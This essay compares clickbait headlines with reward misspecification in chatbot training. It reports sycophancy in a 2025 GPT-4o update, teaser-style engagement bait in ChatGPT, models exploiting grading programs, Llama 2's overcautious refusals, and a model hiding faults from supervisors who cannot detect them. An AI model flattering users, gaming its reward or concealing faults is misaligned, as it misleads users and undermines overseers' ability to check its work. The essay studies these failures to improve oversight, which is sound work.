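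| Title | Clicks | Total watch time | Average per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 40 | 200 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Misleading | 100 | 210 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The misleading title still earns slightly more watch time, because each disappointed viewer adds ten seconds and nothing is subtracted for their disappointment. YouTube might well treat such a small difference as a tie, and a misleading title would probably put off some of the interested viewers. The misleading title would have won by 100 to 40 on clicks alone, so measuring watch time removes most of the reward for misleading people.

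YouTube, however, is loosening its definition of a view. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *YouTube is changing how it counts views* that the platform will soon count a view in every format when a video starts playing, even if the viewer leaves after a second. Hutchinson (2026) also reports, in *YouTube updates Shorts algorithm to put more focus on original content*, that in October YouTube began to favour original videos over aggregator accounts in Shorts, its feed of short videos. Watch time can't reliably distinguish copies from originals, since people can watch a copy for just as long.

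### What Twitter users said they wanted

The Twitter survey that Immorlica and colleagues reused came from a preregistered experiment, meaning the researchers published their main analysis plan in advance. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who took part 1,730 times in total. Each time, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They then asked the person about all of these tweets in random order.

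Among the political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of the latest ones. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46% of the algorithm's choices and 38% of the latest tweets. The algorithm's choices also left people feeling worse about the other side.

When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, people rated the engagement-based algorithm's choices slightly higher overall than the latest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. They rated its political choices lower, by 0.18. If the ratings followed a normal distribution, a random political tweet from the latest ones would be rated higher than a random one from the algorithm about 55% of the time.

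The researchers also re-ranked each person's tweets, about 20 in total, by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The top ten were less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because they included fewer tweets from the other side. Only hostility towards the person's own side fell. Ranking by stated preference could therefore make feeds more one-sided. Ranking hostile tweets lower when the person wanted several tweets equally avoided this without reducing satisfaction.

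The re-ranking was exploratory and could use only tweets already in the two feeds. It also couldn't show how people would change what they write in response, and such changes were a large part of what went wrong on Facebook after 2018.

### What platform staff have learned

In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), Jonathan Stray and Ravi Iyer discuss a review they wrote with other researchers and platform staff. The review grew out of a day-long private workshop with current or former employees of eight platforms. The group settled on about 20 propositions and collected public evidence for each.

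Cunningham reports in *Ranking by Engagement* that experiments consistently find people are more likely to keep using a platform over the long run when its feed is ranked by engagement rather than chronologically. Stray argues that someone who keeps returning for months or years is probably getting something out of the platform.

The review also finds that engagement often goes with lower quality, including clickbait, and that giving quality more weight improves retention, users' tendency to keep coming back. In a 2019 experiment, Facebook removed all quality terms, such as predictions of clickbait, from a version of its feed, and people used the platform less. Iyer, a former employee of Facebook's parent company, Meta, says that such protections reduced engagement in the short term and took two years to show a benefit. A team judged on its current figures would have good reason to remove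 them.

Cunningham separates low-quality content, such as spam and misleading headlines, from "sensitive" content, such as nudity and partisan speech. Both get engagement, but low-quality content tends to drive people away while sensitive content tends to keep them. Platforms have often been disappointed to find that users also say they like sensitive content, although the Twitter users were less keen on the political tweets the algorithm chose. A platform that optimized for retention might therefore remove clickbait without removing outrage.

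Another option is to let people choose for themselves, but Stray says that only 1% or 2% of users use the controls. A simple X that removes a post gets more use. He expected language models to let people ask a feed for, say, fewer videos about trains. Facebook now offers something similar, a chatbot prompt for adding or removing interests (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*).

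### Could any of these be a gold score for headlines?

Dwell time, retention and surveys all capture something about readers' experience that clicks miss, but publishers could also game each of them.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | How a publisher could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | Whether people stay after clicking | Readers who get the news quickly, or from the headline alone | Put the answer at the end |
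| Retention | Whether people keep coming back | Which headline affected them, and harm to those who stay | Run provocative material that brings people back |
| Surveys | Whether people say they are satisfied | People who don't answer, and errors that readers don't notice | Tell readers what they want to hear |

Dwell time is the weakest candidate to replace clicks. A reader who learns the main point from the headline "Peace Talks Fail" and moves on adds no dwell time. When Baidu tested GESE, dwell time rose along with clicks, but that doesn't show that the headlines told people more.

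Retention is better for judging a whole style of headline than a single headline. Suppose again that clickbait lowers a reader's chance of returning from 95% to 94%. At the usual 5% significance level, a publisher would need about 8,000 readers with clickbait and 8,000 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one headline lowered the chance by a hundredth of a percentage point, the test would need about 75 million readers per group, whereas Upworthy's tests averaged about 17,000 showings.

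Surveys come closest to measuring what readers want, but people's answers don't always match what they do. Fortune (2017) reports that many Facebook users say they prefer news to frivolous content but click almost exclusively on baby photos and funny videos. This mismatch makes it hard to decide what to recommend, but it is less of a problem for headlines. A person can sincerely want clear headlines and still click on a vague one, because they have to click to find out what it leaves out.

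Survey results also depend on whom a publisher asks. YouTube's star ratings come from people who have watched the video, so they leave out everyone who saw the title and didn't watch. Facebook's 2014 survey asked people which headlines they preferred, which could include those who would never have clicked. Even so, readers can prefer a headline that misinforms them. To check for this, a publisher could show people only the headline, ask what they think happened, and compare their answers with the article. Doing this for every test would be expensive, but a random sample would be enough to follow a trend. If the results weren't used to choose headlines, writers would have little reason to game them.

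## What does the comparison teach about supervising models without ground truth?

The comparison suggests some useful habits for people who train chatbots, such as keeping one measure of quality out of training. It is less reliable for diagnosing a particular fault, as two episodes with OpenAI's ChatGPT illustrate. OpenAI partly blamed the first on users' approval, much as critics blame clicks for clickbait. The second looked even more like clickbait but probably had a different cause.

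### The flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The update had made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* quotes the model replying "That's incredibly powerful" to someone who said they felt like both a god and a prophet.

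According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its chatbots with several reward signals at once, based on criteria such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and made other changes, including to how the model used its memory of a user. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

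Suppose a candid reply earns 0.2 points more total reward than a flattering one, and each of two changes cuts that lead by 0.15. Either change alone leaves the candid reply ahead, so engineers who tested one change at a time would see no problem. With both changes, the flattering reply leads by 0.1, and training starts to favour it.

The new model did well in OpenAI's tests before launch, and users in a small A/B test liked it. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, adds that users were more likely to come back daily to the winning version, known inside the company as HH. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but the company did not require models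 to pass a test for it before launch. OpenAI trusted the good results over the testers' unease and later called that the wrong decision.

A thumbs-up, like a click, is quick and easy to record, and people may give one to a reply that serves them badly. Collecting more thumbs-ups wouldn't solve that problem, so this looks like misspecification. However, OpenAI hasn't published quality scores from successive stages of training, so outsiders can't tell whether the model got better and then worse. The episode is closer to Baidu's experiment with GESE, in which headlines became unfaithful after researchers removed the reward for faithfulness.

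OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment and didn't separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. Lambert makes a stronger claim, that the feedback signal overpowered the main rewards. He bases this on an intuition that reinforcement learning will always optimize whichever objective is easiest to move.

### The teasers of March 2026

In early 2026, many people complained that ChatGPT was ending its answers like Upworthy headlines. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* collects examples, including a reply about haircuts that mentioned "one very specific mistake stylists make" without saying what it was. After the GPT-4o episode, training was an obvious possible cause. TechRound's *ChatGPT has been flattering you and it could be costing your business* blames a training process that rewarded engagement over honesty, but offers no evidence.

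A researcher tested this explanation in a forum post, *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*. A system prompt contains standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. The researcher left it out and asked OpenAI's GPT-5 models "How can I rake my yard?", a question that had often produced teasers. None appeared in 450 runs. There were also none in the 864 answers that eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then gave to varied questions.

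The timing also suggested that the system prompt was causing the teasers. Judging by complaints on Twitter, several of ChatGPT's models had started using them at about the same time. The researcher could still get teasers on 16 March but not on 17 March. A changed instruction could affect several models overnight, whereas with reinforcement learning each model would have to learn the behavior separately.

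If the runs were independent, finding no teasers in 450 would put the true rate at no more than about 0.7% at 95% confidence, which is far too low to explain the complaints. The broader test provides weaker evidence because only 492 of its 864 answers came from OpenAI's models, and only 126 of those came from GPT-5.3's chat version. For that version, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 2.4%.

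The more important gap is that the researcher didn't restore ChatGPT's instructions to see whether the teasers returned. The researcher acknowledges in the post that training may have left a hidden tendency that a new instruction brought out. This fits the finding that, even without a system prompt, GPT-5.4 mini offered to do extra work in 71% of its answers, compared with 6% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Little rewording would turn such an offer into a teaser.

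OpenAI hasn't given a cause. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) announced on 16 March an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…" and "If you want…". OpenAI didn't specify there whether it had changed the model or its instructions. It also seems to define teasers more broadly than the researcher did, since the test might have counted an answer with "If you want…" as an ordinary offer. OpenAI had released another update to GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March, partly to improve "conversational flow", so a change in training remains possible.

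A changed instruction is still the best explanation. Instructions can change headlines in newsrooms too. Upworthy explicitly told its writers how vague to be, and an editor who issues such a rule can get different headlines the same day, without any new click data. A chatbot that writes clickbait therefore isn't necessarily overoptimized. Someone may have chosen the instruction because it increased engagement, in which case clicks or something like them would still be partly responsible, but nobody has published evidence of that.

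People had made the opposite mistake in April 2025. Some suspected that a phrase in GPT-4o's system prompt about matching the user's "vibe" had made the model sycophantic. Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI later confirmed the phrase wasn't the cause and that rewriting the prompt was only a stopgap while it restored the older model. The text alone couldn't show the cause in either case. To find it, engineers have to run the same model with and without the instructions, and compare it with versions from before and after the suspected training.

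### Keeping one measure out of training

Engineers can check whether a model's other scores are still meaningful by using a measure they never train it on. Lambert describes how Anthropic's researchers split their preference data in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half. They then optimized the policy against one reward model and scored it with both, much as Meta's researchers did with their ad writer.

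Like Meta's check, this one can miss misspecification. If raters like flattery, both scores will rise as the model becomes more sycophantic. The measure kept out of training should therefore be of a different kind from the one used in training. For example, if headlines are optimized for clicks, the separate measure could test what people learn from them.

The testers who disliked HH weren't counting anything, so they could notice a fault that nobody had thought to list. But one correct warning doesn't show how reliable testers are, and OpenAI hasn't published how often they felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. The company has since promised to block launches over testers' concerns of this kind, even when A/B tests look good.

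A measure also becomes less independent once it affects decisions. If a company makes ten versions of a model and releases the one that testers like best, it is doing best-of-n sampling with the testers as the proxy. This is much weaker optimization than training against their opinions, but it still favours versions whose faults testers miss.

### Stopping early and limiting drift

In Gao and colleagues' curves, stopping optimization at the right moment would have avoided the decline. Engineers usually limit drift with a KL penalty, which Lambert calls the main control in practice. With either method, they need some estimate of the gold score to decide where to stop, and they lack one on tasks without ground truth. Stopping early also helps only if there are early gains to keep, and Sahoo and Shenk's experiment with legal questions showed no sign of any.

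Headlines lengthened too slowly for an editor to notice by comparing this year's with last year's. Chatbots also change through a series of updates, so comparing each version only with the previous one could miss gradual drift. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it expected the April update to be fairly subtle.

Small steps can add up faster than they appear to. Suppose each update shifts a normally distributed feature of the answers in the same direction, and each moves the model 2 nats from the previous version. In this simple case the square roots of the divergences add, so after five updates the model is

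(5 × √2)² = 50 nats

from where it started, not 10. Engineers will see the whole distance only if they compare each version with the original.

### Combining several measures

Baidu's faithfulness reward is the best evidence for combining measures, since the full system gained predicted clicks without losing entailment. But the GPT-4o episode suggests that more measures are not always better. OpenAI was already combining several, and adding another reduced the influence of the most important one.

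A weighted sum causes part of the problem because it lets a gain on one measure offset a loss on another. On Facebook, enough angry comments could outweigh any number of readers who quietly disliked a post. An editor who refuses to publish a false headline follows a different kind of rule, under which no number of clicks can make up for the falsehood. Engineers can do the same by giving no reward to an answer that fails an honesty check. But the check has to detect dishonesty, and a model trained to pass it may learn to do so without becoming more honest.

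The measures also need different blind spots. Suppose engineers average k proxies whose errors each have a variance of 1, and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is then

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k.

Averaging ten proxies cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.1 if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 0.82 if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. With that correlation, averaging a hundred proxies would barely reduce the variance further.

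Engagement measures probably share many of their errors. HH did better on both users' preferences and daily return visits, so the second measure seemed to confirm the first. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) suggests that conversation length could be just as misleading. The study examined logs from heavy chatbot users, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few months. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the person or the chatbot, conversations continued more than twice as long as after other messages. They also tended to continue longer when the chatbot misrepresented its sentience.

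These are correlations, and people who are already deeply attached to a chatbot may both talk for longer and prompt more such messages. Still, a company that added conversation length to its reward could end up encouraging the same behaviour that approval already encourages.

### Asking for a considered judgement

People can judge some answers better after they have had time to act on them. Someone with a weak business plan, for example, may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant but feel differently six months later. YouTube asks viewers to rate videos they have watched, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes a plan to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

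People came back more often to the version that flattered them, so return visits can't replace that later judgement, and someone has to ask them for it. *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (Vendrov and Nixon, 2019) proposed that recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show people on sites such as YouTube and Netflix, should aim for what users would want if they had more information and more time to think.

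In the online discussion, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, described several ways this could go wrong. A company could collect only a limited number of considered judgements, so it would train a reward model to predict the rest. That model might give high scores to harmful content unlike anything in its training data. The people who answered might not be typical. People might also judge too severely in retrospect, removing every guilty pleasure until the service was so dull that they stopped using it.

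Shah's first two objections concern estimation error, so more and better-chosen data could help. The third is harder to answer, because it is unclear whether to go by a person's wish to watch a silly video or by their later regret. This conflict is less serious for headlines and factual answers, because few people, on reflection, want to be wrong about what happened.

### Watching for changes in style

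Changes in wording are easy to measure and don't require a gold score, so they can serve as an early warning. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which counting words led engineers to a faulty reward. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The engineers weren't alarmed until a later model, GPT-5.4, mentioned the creatures even more often.

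The engineers found that the word "goblin" was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That setting produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins, or roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. Its system prompt asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference. But when the engineers compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creatures, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

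The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt. During training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in those answers as in answers with the prompt, although the engineers had applied the reward only to the latter. Some of the models' own answers also became examples for later training, much as headline writers learn from one another's successes. By the time OpenAI found the cause, it had started training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit.

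Unlike the test of the March teasers, this investigation could identify the cause, because the engineers could inspect the reward as well as the answers. The comparison with clickbait would have suggested the right cause, since a slight preference in the reward had turned into a mannerism, as with "shocking" in the Upworthy experiments.

Counting words has limits, though. The engineers checked for "goblin" only because a safety researcher had noticed the word a few times and asked them to include it. They later found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were overused too, while most uses of "frog" were appropriate. Sycophancy is harder to count, because the same praise may be deserved in one conversation and not in another.

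Language models can look for subtler patterns. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) includes instructions for a grader that looks for cliffhangers, hints about future conversations, attempts to make users feel guilty for being away, and other hooks. Such graders make mistakes too. In the test of the March teasers, a language model flagged three answers as engagement bait, and the researcher judged all three false alarms.

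Style can also change for the better. Lambert compares models before and after preference training and finds that the later versions tend to keep the same facts but replace long blocks of prose with a definition, headings and numbered lists. A shift in style is therefore a reason to read a sample of answers before deciding whether to reverse the training.

### Expecting a repair to fail in a new way

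Facebook's turn to comments, which rewarded publishers for provoking arguments, supports this lesson most clearly. Chatbot rankings have had similar problems. Lambert recalls that automated judges favoured long answers so strongly that a model with 7 billion parameters appeared to beat GPT-4. The maintainers of two rankings then corrected for length.

Ranking chatbots by people's votes didn't remove the incentive to tailor answers to the judge. In April 2025 Meta reported that a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers. Meta had tuned that version for the site's voters, and it gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis. When the site later ranked the model Meta had actually released, it came far lower.

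But some repairs last, such as YouTube's move to watch time, which removed much of the reward for misleading titles. Some chatbots were overly cautious in 2023. Llama 2, for example, refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way to stop a program. Lambert writes that such refusals soon faded as a problem. The lesson is to look for easy ways to game a new measure before people or models find them. For instance, if engineers trained a chatbot against the hooks that *EUDAIMONIA* lists, they should check whether it had stopped withholding useful information or had only stopped saying that it was withholding it.

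### What headlines can't teach

Headlines can't show where a language model's quality will peak. Nobody has measured the peak for headlines, and the figure wouldn't apply to language models anyway. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the peak depended on the size of the reward model and the amount of data, and an A/B test has no equivalent of either.

Headlines also can't show how errors change as models become more capable. Headline writers in 2020 had more data than those in 2000, but they weren't much cleverer, and their editors could understand everything they did. A more capable model may find faults in its reward that earlier models couldn't. Lambert points out that this already happens on tasks with automatic checks, where models sometimes exploit the grading program instead of solving the problem. A ground truth doesn't help if the model can interfere with how people check its answers.

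The biggest difference is how easily the judge can check the work. A reader who suspects that a headline is misleading can open the article and find out in a minute. Someone supervising expert work may have no such check. A hospital manager who asks a model for a treatment plan, or an official who asks for a safety analysis of a new reactor, could read every word and still miss a serious mistake.

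A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose hiding a fault earns a model an extra reward G if the supervisor misses it and costs L if the supervisor finds it. If p is the chance of finding it, hiding the fault pays on average whenever

p < G/(G + L).

With a penalty nine times as large as the gain, hiding a fault is worthwhile only if the supervisor finds fewer than one fault in ten. Readers who open the article will usually do better than that. But if a supervisor can't recognize the fault at all, the chance of detection is zero and no penalty is large enough to discourage hiding it. Asking for a considered judgement doesn't help either, because more time is of little use to someone who lacks the knowledge to judge.

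Flattery falls between these cases. People can often recognize it if they look for it, but they may not want to, and they can't easily compare the reply they got with the one they should have received. The evidence from headlines is therefore more useful for everyday conversation than for scientific or technical work that only experts can check.

### Can work on recommender systems help?

Vendrov and Nixon made the broadest case for learning from platforms. They argued that recommender systems and more powerful future AI share several technical problems, such as learning what people value from limited feedback, explaining themselves to users and withstanding manipulation. Recommenders already had billions of users and faced constant attack from propagandists and companies seeking better rankings, so researchers could try an idea and soon find out whether it worked, which is much harder with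 systems that don't exist yet.

They estimated that 10 to 30 researchers working for three to five years could lead to well-designed recommenders about three years sooner. They also estimated that aligning recommenders might solve 1% to 10% of the problem of aligning artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). These figures were guesses, and Vendrov reported "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything".

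They also saw ways the work could backfire. Success with recommenders might give people false confidence in more powerful systems to which the same methods didn't apply. A tool for reducing anger in a feed could also be used to increase it. A partly successful system might suppress justified anger, such as anger at a government's failure to prepare for a hurricane.

Shah's main objection was that the post gave little evidence that recommenders were harming anyone. Without a clear problem to solve, he argued, researchers couldn't be confident that a change would do more good than harm. He added that anyone who mainly wanted to make future AI safe should work on that directly. Vendrov came to agree that the evidence of harm was weak, and the post now has a note saying so. But he still thought some changes would be valuable, such as letting people describe what they want in ordinary language.

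Shah and Vendrov also disagreed about how similar the systems are. Shah thought the central concern about advanced AI was that it would make plans in situations it hadn't met before, and that recommenders don't do this. Vendrov replied that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning could produce complex new sequences of actions. Shah doubted this, arguing that most such systems are better understood as repeating what has worked in the past.

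An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender didn't know how to measure whether a recommender served its users' interests, and so couldn't tell whether a change was progress. If people cancelled their subscriptions after Netflix showed them what they had said they wanted, it would be unclear whether the stated wish or the cancellation reflected their real preference. Supervising a model without a gold score poses the same problem, and work on recommenders can't supply a solution if the people who build them haven't found one.

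The case for using recommenders as a testing ground has also become weaker since 2019. By April 2025 ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so AI companies can now study human feedback at a similar scale on the systems they want to improve. Platforms can still offer a longer record of how organizations behave when a measure looks good but some staff are worried. OpenAI knew about sycophancy before it released the GPT-4o update, but it had no rule that would have let its testers' doubts stop the launch.
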